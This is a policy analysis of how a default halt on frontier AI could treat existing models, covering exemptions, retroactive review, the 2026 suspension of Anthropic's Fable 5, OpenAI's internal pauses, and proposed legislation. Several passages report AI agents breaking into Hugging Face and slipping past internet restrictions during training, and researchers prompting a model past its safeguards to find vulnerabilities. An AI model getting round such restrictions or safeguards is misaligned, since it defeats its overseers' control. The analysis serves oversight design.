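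*Impacts of the Clean Air Act on the Power Sector from 1938-1994* predicts that companies will respond to a rule before it arrives when their investments are large, durable and expensive to modify. Power plant owners may adjust gradually, depending on how old they expect a plant to be when regulation comes, or suddenly, when news changes their expectations. Frontier models are large investments, but they are not normally durable, because a better model replaces them within a year or so. A halt would make them durable by stopping the replacements, which would give companies more reason to rush ahead of it.

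Under the European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems, once a maker has lawfully put a single unit on the market before the relevant date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. If an AI halt had a similar exemption, a developer could release its model to one friendly customer before the cutoff and to everyone else the following year.

An earlier cut-off date removes much of the reward for rushing. If the law passes in September but exempts only models finished by 1 March, the day it was announced, the October run counts as new however fast the developer works, so the developer might as well test it properly. The drawback is that some companies that legally finished models between March and September will need safety cases to keep serving them. Requiring a safety case is different from punishing them for the training. The US Constitution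 forbids criminal punishment for acts that were legal at the time, so any prison terms would have to be for conduct after the law took effect.

Developers might still hurry to beat a date they expect Congress to choose. An unannounced date that takes effect on publication would leave them even less time, but it would be hard for Congress to keep the date secret because legislatures debate in public and companies follow those debates. A regulator that already had the power to set the date could keep it secret more easily. Congress or the regulator could also choose a date well before the announcement, such as the start of the year. Hurrying would not help then, but more of the models that people use would need review.

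### The advantage to companies with exempt models

After the cut-off date, a company with an exempt model can keep selling it. A rival that wants to train a comparable model has to pay for a safety case and earns nothing from the model while it waits for a decision. Customers who might have switched stay with the first company, so it can charge more and has less need to improve its service. It can spend some of the extra revenue on the safety case for its next model.

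Stavins uses this mechanism to explain why established firms often support strict standards for newcomers. A rule that limits an industry's output can raise prices and profits, but the higher profits last only if new firms can't easily enter. Strict standards raise entrants' costs, which keeps them out less conspicuously than a ban would. Established firms that don't plan to expand gain the most.

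Exempting existing models would make a long halt more comfortable for OpenAI and Anthropic, so they might be slow to produce the evidence that would let everyone continue. This doesn't show that they want a halt for commercial reasons, since the rule would also hold back the larger models both plan to train.

The advantage is hardest to defend when a start-up could wait indefinitely for permission to build a model no more capable than one the public can already buy from OpenAI. Making it wait would keep another company from holding weights that somebody could steal, but this safety benefit seems small compared with the commercial effect. Newcomers could avoid part of the problem by building on exempt open-weight models, if the rule lets them modify those models. A time limit on the exemption would also help, because the established companies would eventually have to write safety cases for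 their exempt models.

### Power plants under the Clean Air Act

The best-studied exemption is for older power plants in the United States. The 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act set emission standards for new plants and exempted existing ones, on the assumption that the old plants would close and cleaner ones would replace them. Flatt and Connolly write in *'Grandfathered' Air Pollution Sources and Pollution Control* that people expected the exemption to be temporary.

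When progress was slower than expected, Congress created the New Source Review program through amendments passed in 1977. Under the program, an old plant would lose its exemption if its owner made a major modification that increased emissions. The amendments also in effect required new coal plants to have scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust, and this widened the cost gap between old and new plants.

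The old plants lasted a long time. More than 30 years after the 1970 amendments, Potts found in a Harvard law journal article that over 60% of power plants were still wholly exempt from many of the Act's requirements. After the Obama administration issued its Clean Power Plan in 2015, Power Magazine reported that most of the remaining coal plants from before 1970 were finally expected to retire within several years.

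Stavins explains why with a simple model. A machine costs M to buy, brings in net revenue NR per year, and costs C(t) per year to maintain, which rises with its age t. A firm buys a machine if the total of NR − C(t) over its working life, discounted for interest, is at least M. With perfect competition, the firm runs the machine until age T, when C(T) = NR and maintenance uses up all the revenue. A rule that applies only to new machines raises M. Nobody buys a new machine until NR has risen enough to cover the higher price, and the higher NR makes old machines worth running for longer. If the old machines are also dirtier, a stricter standard for new ones can increase total pollution for a while.

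This seems to have happened with cars. Stavins reports a 1982 study in which Howard Gruenspecht estimated how prices affected new car sales and scrapping, and combined this with a separate estimate of how much the 1981 emission standards raised the cost of a car. The standards cut new car sales by 2% to 5% over the first five years. Carbon monoxide emissions rose by about 1% over the first four years and hydrocarbons by up to 2%, while nitrogen oxides fell throughout. But by 1990, carbon monoxide was 4.5% lower than it would otherwise have been, and hydrocarbons were 15% lower.

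The evidence that regulation kept old power plants in service longer is stronger than the evidence that it increased pollution. One study that Stavins surveys, by Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue, found that regulation raised the age of plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983, but mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions. Another, by Stanton, found that utilities used old plants more heavily because the scrubbers on new ones cost so much to operate.

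In *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, a preliminary draft, Bushnell and Wolfram (2006) found what they call suggestive evidence that exempting existing plants from the rules for new ones lengthened their lives. Their first comparison seemed to contradict this, because plants in areas with strict rules for new plants were more likely to retire than plants in lenient areas. But a replacement can be built in another county, and where the surrounding areas were strict too, making a replacement expensive anywhere nearby, plants in strict areas were much less likely to retire. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) used a new dataset of state sulphur dioxide rules and also found that the exemption made old boilers less likely to retire.

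Bushnell and Wolfram also studied what happened when the government began policing modifications more strictly. In 1999 it sued seven utilities and the Tennessee Valley Authority over work going back 15 to 20 years, which it said the owners had wrongly treated as routine maintenance. Plants that already had scrubbers had much less to lose from a lawsuit, so the researchers used them as a control group. Plants at risk of losing their exemption cut their capital spending more than the control group, but their fuel efficiency did not worsen. A later version of the study, *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, found no discernible effect on emissions either.

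Some owners did avoid useful work. In 2000, Detroit Edison wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a design that would have let the plant burn less fuel. After an official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ruled that this was a major modification, the company agreed to limit the plant's output to its previous level. An AI developer that knew how to fix a flaw in an exempt model might similarly leave it unfixed to avoid losing the exemption.

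In other ways, the comparison with AI fails. New power plants were usually cleaner than the ones they replaced, so keeping old plants open worsened air pollution. New AI models are usually more capable and so potentially more dangerous, and a halt is largely meant to keep people on older models. An exemption would increase the danger in the way Stavins describes only if the halt also blocked models safer than the existing ones.

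Old plants also wear out eventually, even with maintenance, but model weights don't. Companies usually retire a model because a better one has arrived, which a halt would prevent. There is also a limit to how much coal an old plant can burn, whereas a company can run an exempt model on as many computers as it can find. A full exemption for AI could therefore outlast the one for power plants and cover much more activity each year.

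### Chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 exempted a far larger group, the roughly 62,000 chemicals already in use. A company had to notify the EPA before making a new chemical, but existing ones could stay on the market without review. The EPA could restrict an existing chemical if it showed that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk. However, it generally needed some evidence of risk or widespread exposure before it could order the tests that might show this.

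The EPA restricted only a handful of the exempt chemicals over the next four decades. It tried to ban most uses of asbestos, which causes cancer, but a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991. Congress rewrote the law in 2016 to require the agency to review existing chemicals. This history shows that an exemption meant to end when new evidence appears can last for decades if nobody has to produce the evidence.

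An AI regulator would have some advantages over the EPA. It would have dozens of models to examine instead of tens of thousands of chemicals, and a few large companies would hold most of the records. But it might have to retest a model whenever the model's scaffolding improves, whereas the results of a good chemical test remain valid because the chemical's properties don't change.

### The end date in the EU AI Act

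The EU AI Act already exempts existing general-purpose AI models for a fixed time. Its duties for these models took effect on 2 August 2025. Under Article 111(3), companies that put a model on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this paragraph. The amendments replaced Article 111(2), on high-risk systems, and added a fourth paragraph, which gave existing systems that generate synthetic media or text until 2 December 2026 to mark their output. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), updated after the amendments, still lists August 2027 as the deadline for the older general-purpose models.

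It is too early to say whether the deadline will hold, and the Act is only loosely comparable to a halt. Its duties for these models mostly cover documentation, copyright and, for the most capable ones, assessing and reducing risks. None of them requires a company to get permission to continue, so companies had little incentive to rush. OpenAI, for example, published gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, three days too late to get the extra two years to comply.

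The new paragraph on high-risk systems is more useful to the drafters of a halt. It exempts systems that reach the market before the high-risk duties begin to apply, and the same amendments postponed those duties. For one large group of systems, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A company that launches such a system in early 2027 would have missed the exemption under the original timetable but now qualifies. The exemption lasts until the company significantly changes the system's design, or until August 2030 if the system is meant for public authorities.

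The same could happen to a default-halt rule if its cut-off date were the day the rule took effect. A 16-month postponement would then exempt another 16 months of new models, which would include several generations at the pace of 2026. Drafters can prevent this by writing a fixed cut-off date into the law, as the EU did for general-purpose models. A later start would then give companies more time to prepare without exempting any more models.

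## Reviewing and withdrawing models already in use

If legislators decide against an exemption, existing models would face retroactive review, in which they must pass the same test as new ones. A regulator would have to list the models, decide which to examine first, say what companies may do with a model until its review is finished, judge the evidence, and act when a model fails. Most of this is ordinary administration, but the rule on what companies may do during the review determines whether the review halts anything.

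### Listing the models and ordering the queue

The regulator could quickly start a list of models to review from developers' compute records. The list should include unreleased models, models that only staff use, and retired models whose weights are still stored. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would make large developers register with a new official in the Commerce Department. But its public registry would list developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, while a reviewer would need a register of models that also shows where each developer keeps its copies.

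Several products can use the same weights. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model and that Mythos has fewer safeguards. A reviewer could test the shared model once and judge each product's safeguards separately.

The order of review matters because reviewers will be scarce. Suppose a regulator lists 40 models and has five teams, each needing three months per model. The teams finish 20 models a year, so the last few wait about two years. Reviewing the oldest first would spend most of the first year on the weakest models. It makes more sense to start with the most capable and break ties by number of users and weakness of safeguards. A model that only staff use may also belong near the front if it has access to the company's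 systems.

The queue might never empty, because safety cases go out of date. In the worked sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a developer needs a new one after a year's worth of improvement in prompting and scaffolding, or after extra training that uses 10% of the pretraining compute, which is 10^25 operations for their imaginary model. A served model would need review again every year even if its weights hadn't changed, and sooner if the developer trained it heavily. A regulator could add other triggers, such as a serious incident or a successful attack on the safeguards.

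With 40 models and cases that last a year, the five teams would have to complete 40 reviews a year but could manage only 20. About half of the models would be off at any time if a model may run only with a current case, or running on expired cases if models may stay on while they wait. Repeat reviews should be quicker than first ones, since much of the argument carries over, but a regulator that plans only for first reviews will fall behind when the repeat reviews come due.

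### Whether a model stays on while it waits

Suppose a company has served a model since June and the review begins in December. If the company can keep serving the model until the regulator decides, the review is an audit. The burden of proof is in practice back on the regulator, because the model stays in use unless the regulator finds a problem. Requiring the company to switch the model off until a reviewer accepts its safety case would make the review a halt, even with the same test, evidence and reviewers.

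The choice also determines who loses from delay. If a model stays on during review, its company has little reason to hurry and may gain by sending incomplete data or disputing each request. If the model is off, the company will quickly send everything the regulator asks for and soon complain to Congress. The regulator then comes under pressure to accept weak cases, particularly if hospitals or banks depend on the model.

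A deadline can combine the two, as in a fixed-term exemption. The rule then has to cover cases where the regulator misses the deadline through no fault of the company. If the delay extends the permission, companies have a reason to overwhelm reviewers with paperwork. If it doesn't, a company may have to withdraw a good model because the regulator is short of staff. The second version is the true default halt, and legislators who choose it should fund enough reviewers.

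The regulator could also limit how a model is used during the wait. It could bar the company from taking new customers, giving the model tools that run code, or using the model in its own research. These limits would reduce the risk without cutting off people who already depend on the model.

### Old medicines and idle reactors

The United States once reviewed thousands of medicines while they stayed on sale. In 1962, Congress began to require evidence that a new drug works, not only that it is safe, and extended the requirement to drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved since 1938. In 1966 the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess those drugs, and panels of outside experts rated the claims made for each one. By 1984 the FDA had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 not effective, with 167 still undecided.

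The experts caused little of this delay, since they finished most of their work by 1969. The FDA then had to turn their ratings into decisions, and manufacturers could ask for hearings or go to court. Upjohn used these options to keep Panalba, a combination of two antibiotics, on the market into 1970. In 1972 a federal court ordered the FDA to speed up after the American Public Health Association sued. In 1973 the Supreme Court let the FDA withdraw a drug without a hearing if the manufacturer had no well-controlled studies to offer. With that ruling, manufacturers bore in practice the burden of proof that Congress had assigned them in 1962.

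Japan did the opposite with its nuclear reactors. It had 54 before the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Over the next 14 months, operators shut them for routine inspections and then kept them shut, apart from two that ran for about a year. A new regulator brought in stricter standards in July 2013 and applied them to old reactors as well as new ones. The first reactor restarted under these standards in August 2015. By the end of 2024, 17 had passed and 14 had restarted, with local politics and lawsuits holding up the others.

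| | US medicines | Japanese reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Status during review | On sale | Off, with a brief exception for two |
| Duration | 22 years from the law to 1984, with 167 products undecided | 25 months from the new standards to the first restart, with many reactors still off after 11 years |
| Share passed | 65% of products | 31% of reactors, with 26% restarted |
| Main cost | Patients paid for and took about a thousand products that did not work | Extra imported fuel, which the government put at about 3.6 trillion yen in fiscal 2013 |

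The pass rates aren't really comparable. Japan's regulator had formally rejected only one reactor by the end of 2024, after the owner failed to rule out an active fault beneath it. Owners scrapped 21, including the six at the damaged plant, and many of the rest were still waiting or had never applied. When a product is off during the review, many owners drop weak candidates rather than pay to prepare a case. AI companies would probably retire many older models for the same reason, which would shorten the queue.

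For AI, the medicines review is the more worrying precedent. The FDA could be slow because an ineffective drug harms patients one at a time. A regulator worried about a single catastrophe has to act faster. But Japan's method was expensive because the whole fleet was off at once and the country had to buy a substitute from abroad. An AI regulator could avoid much of that cost by switching off only the most capable models during review and leaving older ones on for customers to use.

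### What a record of use adds to a safety case

A developer that has served a model for a year can offer evidence that doesn't exist for a new model. Its logs show what people ask for, how often the safeguards block a request, and what users do next. Its incident history shows how the model failed and how long the company took to notice and respond. The public also finds weaknesses that testers miss. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, government bodies and outside organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its launch. Three days after the launch, the US government had heard of a way around them.

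Some of this record may not exist. To investigate attacks, Anthropic introduced a requirement to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days, which it described as a costly change of policy. A regulator that asks for two years of logs may therefore find that the company deleted them or never kept them. The rule should require companies to preserve logs from the day it becomes law, which may be long before the first review.

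Monitoring has gaps too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's earlier monitoring did not cover all of its training runs and internal uses with tools. Its newer system reads a model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every word or part of a word) and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A safety case could use records from such a system, but only for the period and activities it covered.

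Missed incidents also weaken the statistical evidence from a clean record. With n requests and no recorded failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to 3/(nd) if monitoring catches only a fraction d of failures. With a billion requests and monitoring that catches one failure in ten, a clean log is consistent with up to 30 failures. A few years' record would not be useful evidence about catastrophes even if monitoring were perfect.

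Logs also provide little evidence about abilities that nobody has drawn out. Users mostly ask for help with ordinary work, and the scaffolding they use this year may be much weaker than next year's. If a filter blocks every request about bioweapons, the log contains no evidence of how good the answers would have been, which matters if someone steals the weights and runs them without the filter. The reviewer therefore needs fresh tests with the safeguards off, just as for a new model, and should use the logs to supplement them.

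### Acting on a failure

When a served model fails, the regulator can restrict it, roll it back or withdraw it. A restriction might limit the model to certain customers or remove its internet access. A rollback replaces it with an earlier version, which should have passed its own review because older safeguards may be worse. Withdrawal ends all access. The mildest measure that fixes the problem is usually best, but the company must be technically able to carry it out. A lack of that ability caused problems in the summer of 2026.

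### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied inside the United States and abroad, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

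The trigger was a report from researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic later repeated the work with other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders have only the company's technical account.

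The Commerce Department relied on export control law. It sent an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a company immediately and without public consultation, according to the legal site Lawfare. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted people of every foreign nationality. The letter also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

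Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of those laws. The main legal doubt is whether using a model remotely counts as an export, since the user receives answers but never the weights. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and had said that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, but Harvard Law Review finds this argument strained. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The law seems to fit a transfer of weights much better than the withdrawal of a chatbot, because handing over weights probably would be an export.

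On 18 June, four House members from both parties wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they requested the technical evidence and asked whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first and whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard. They also asked what it would take to restore the model and who would decide. Answers to all of these questions should be published before a retroactive review begins.

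The department eased the order in stages. On 26 June it let certain trusted partners use Mythos again because it had decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable became publicly available again on 1 July. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos.

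To return Fable to use, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Fable passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, in effect rolling back the model for that request only. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. At a failure rate of 1%, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, if the attempts were independent. Anthropic says that whatever gets through is too vague to help an attacker.

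The company also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, to report serious attacks on those safeguards, and to supply computing power for government research. In a letter quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". It is unclear which of these promises were conditions of return and which Anthropic offered to improve relations.

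Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. They could still use Anthropic's other models, so the disruption was probably tolerable for most. Customers who needed the strongest model for security work lost more. The European Union secured an offer of access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

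A widely used model was off for 18 days while its maker gathered evidence that it was safe enough to return. A retroactive review with the model off would work this way, except that in this case nobody had written down the standard. Anthropic objected that one narrow bypass should not be enough for a recall, and that the same standard would stop almost every new release in the industry. Its objection to the threshold has merit. But its other defence, that rival models can do the same things, would be dangerous in a general review, because no model would fail if each company could cite the others' models. A regulator should compare each model's risk with a fixed level, and treat similar models alike by reviewing them together.

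### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were voluntary and mostly affected work inside the company. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the affected work item by item to decide what could resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.

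On 18 August, a significant number of training and evaluation jobs involving Astra were still off until they could be moved to more secure systems. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first, which was a sensible order. This was a small retroactive review in which jobs stayed off by default.

Customers seem to have noticed little of the August pause. The technology site tbreak reported that it covered training and that OpenAI kept serving customers in the United Arab Emirates. This is consistent with OpenAI's own account that the paused use was in its research clusters.

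The September pause was wider. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Taken literally, that could include customers' use of those models with tools. ChatGPT appears to have kept running, so the pause probably applied only to internal use, but the wording is ambiguous.

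IANS also reports that OpenAI's safety case had rested on an assumption that failed. Such a failure should trigger a new review, since scheduled reviews alone would not have caught it. A safety case should list its assumptions in a form that staff can monitor, so that the permission lapses when one proves false.

### Who could order a withdrawal

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Since August 2026, it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on providers that refuse. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and can make the provider's promises binding. It can demand measures to reduce risk only where its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, but it can request withdrawal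 wherever that is necessary and appropriate.

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a power of this kind for the United States. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei wanted an agency, similar to the aviation regulator, that could block or withdraw models. The article appeared the week Anthropic released Fable, its newest model, and within days the government had withdrawn Fable by other means.

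Anthropic's detailed version, the Advanced AI Framework (2026), is more cautious. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, covering every model they serve externally and any substantially riskier models they use internally. An independent evaluator would review the report. The agency could act if reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time and access, or if the report or the evaluation showed a significant risk of catastrophe. It could fine the developer, block its further models and, "in extreme cases", restrict models already in use. Anthropic also suggests that the agency might have to sue and should not act on its own assessment of risk.

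Part of this comes close to a default halt. A developer commits a violation if it fails to produce a report or gives the evaluator too little access, even if nobody has shown that its model is dangerous. Under the harshest remedy, it could therefore have to withdraw a model already on the market because evidence is missing. But the framework reserves that remedy for extreme cases, and a late report would hardly count as one.

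The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed on procedure. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte and one of those colleagues, Scott Franklin, had signed the June letter to Lutnick. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee.

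The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It sets no cut-off date for these orders and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, so an order could apply to existing models. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

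The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days and needs only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days. The Secretary would then have 30 days to decide and would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times with a new finding each time. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful breach could bring up to 10 years in prison.

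A model could therefore stay off for at most 135 days without a renewal. After that, it would come back if the Secretary did nothing, whereas a default-halt rule would keep it off until the developer made its case. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would be useful alongside such a rule for dangers that appear after a reviewer has accepted a safety case, but it couldn't replace the review.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That looks like a response to the Fable order. However, the Commerce Department based that order on military-intelligence uses, and a future Secretary could do the same and argue that the limit doesn't apply. The limit could also obstruct a default-halt rule. Under the bill, other laws can authorise such restrictions only if they expressly refer to its emergency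 section, so Congress would have to make the two laws compatible.

### What remains after a withdrawal

A withdrawn model's weights stay on the company's disks, just as a retired model's do, so staff may still be able to use them and a thief could still steal them. There may be several copies, too. Customers could reach Fable through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services as well as Anthropic's own, so an inspector would have to ask each company what it holds. (Copies that the public has downloaded are beyond the reach of any order to the developer.)

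Anthropic's framework treats the security of weights as a separate duty, because a model that is safe to deploy is not safe if someone can steal it. Security matters even more for a model that a regulator has just found too dangerous to deploy. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a developer's storage of a model, and the Act would require large developers to describe how they protect unpublished weights. However, its emergency orders cover only development, deployment and internal use. The Secretary could stop a company from running a model but would have no clear power to make it move the weights to safer storage or delete them.

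Deletion is the only complete protection against theft, but it can't be undone if the regulator was wrong, which is a real possibility after a hurried decision. It also destroys evidence that investigators may want after an incident, and a model that researchers could use to develop better tests. It is hard to verify, since nobody can prove that no other copy exists. Anthropic publicly promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, so a deletion order would force it to break that promise.

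Secure storage seems a better default than deletion for a model that might be released again. The company could encrypt the weights, keep them on machines with no network connection, and split the key with the regulator so that neither could decrypt them alone. A model would be deleted only if nobody expects to make it safe, and only after the company has had time to appeal. Either way, the withdrawal order should specify what happens to the weights, who verifies it, and whether staff may keep using the model in the meantime.

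## When an upgraded model counts as a new one

A default-halt rule needs a test for when an upgraded model must return to review, because a developer may change a model the week after it is reviewed. If every change created a new model, the regulator would receive far more safety cases than it could read, most of them about trivial changes. But without any further review, a company could make an exempt or approved model much more capable under the same name.

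### Four ways to upgrade a model

Fine-tuning for a task adjusts a finished model's weights with a fairly small set of examples, such as records of people using a web browser. It typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. A ban on all training would cover it, but a rule with a compute threshold would miss it unless the rule adds up the compute from separate runs.

Large-scale reinforcement learning also changes the weights, and it can use more compute than the original training. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor said that only about a quarter of the compute used to train the final model went into the base model, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much as Moonshot's.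 Moonshot described that work as continued pretraining and reinforcement learning in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026).

Two months later, Cursor released Composer 2.5 on the same base. According to the handyai newsletter's *Model Drop* (2026), Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the total compute this time, or nearly six times as much as the base. A rule about training would cover runs of this size only if it counted post-training and applied to companies that start from someone else's weights.

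New scaffolding, such as a program that divides a job among several copies of the model, takes mostly staff time to build. It doesn't change the weights or use training compute, so a rule about training would not cover it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models in use, argues that an agent's capability lies in the scaffolding as much as in the model.

A model can use more computation per answer without any change to its weights or, in the simplest case, its software. It reasons for longer, or it produces many answers and a program picks the best. Whoever runs the model pays for the extra computation each time somebody asks a question. A rule about training would not cover this, and even a ban on modifying models might not, because many products let users change the amount of computation whenever they like.

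### What cheap upgrades were worth in 2023

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) expresses the gains from 14 upgrades of the time as equivalent increases in training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute C gets a better test score after an upgrade, and a model without the upgrade would need compute C′ to match that score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the upgrade improved that score as much as using five times the training compute would have.

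Most of the gains were above 5, and some were above 20. The table gives five of them.

| Upgrade | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost as a share of training compute | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on tests of facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on human preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests | About 0.31% | Unchanged |
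| LATS: scaffolding that turns the model into an agent | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Chain of thought: asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Verification: a second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Davidson and colleagues worked from published results and ran no experiments. The results often allowed only a lower limit on the gain, and the researchers had little confidence in any single estimate. A high gain on one test also doesn't make a model better at everything. A small model with a calculator may beat a much larger one at arithmetic and still write worse essays.

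*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that upgrades using little compute can do much. It notes that significant improvements to open models have previously required roughly tenfold increases in training, at which point a developer might as well build its own model. The two papers are compatible if upgrades using little compute mostly bring narrow gains and broad gains require much more. Narrow gains should still worry a regulator, since a model that is mediocre at almost everything could be dangerous if it were very good at finding software vulnerabilities.

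### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

A more recent example of scaffolding comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to learn without instructions. The model plays through a harness, the scaffolding that connects it to the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model after every move, and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. In July, OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and summarise old messages instead. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

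In September ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, made its own comparison of two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own methods of preserving reasoning and shortening long records. ARC Prize published both results the same day, and nobody had trained the model between the runs. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000.

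The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% on the adapter. At the high setting, the scores were 54.8% and 99.9%. The harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra still scored 96.7% on the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best score on the Standard harness.

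The same results show that the effect of extra computation can be unpredictable. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with the setting at none, 17.5% at low and 62.7% at the maximum. On the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six settings.

The 37-point gain from the adapter doesn't show how much more capable Astra became in general. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so part of the gain probably comes from removing a handicap. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize warns that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. The adapter might add much less or much more to a model's ability to design a pathogen, and the games can't show which. A score of 99.9% also leaves almost no room to measure further improvement.

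But the handicap also matters to a regulator, because if a developer supports its safety case with tests on a poor harness, the reviewer could approve a model that becomes much more capable once a customer connects it properly. The allowance for better scaffolding in Buhl and colleagues' sketch may therefore need to be large, and reviewers should start from the best harness available at the time of the test.

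### Legal tests for a new model

The simplest test counts any modified model as new. It is hard to evade, but it treats a corrected date format the same as six months of reinforcement learning. Companies that change their products every week would either flood the regulator with filings or stop making small improvements. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act's pause reportedly goes further than this test and forbids modifications altogether.

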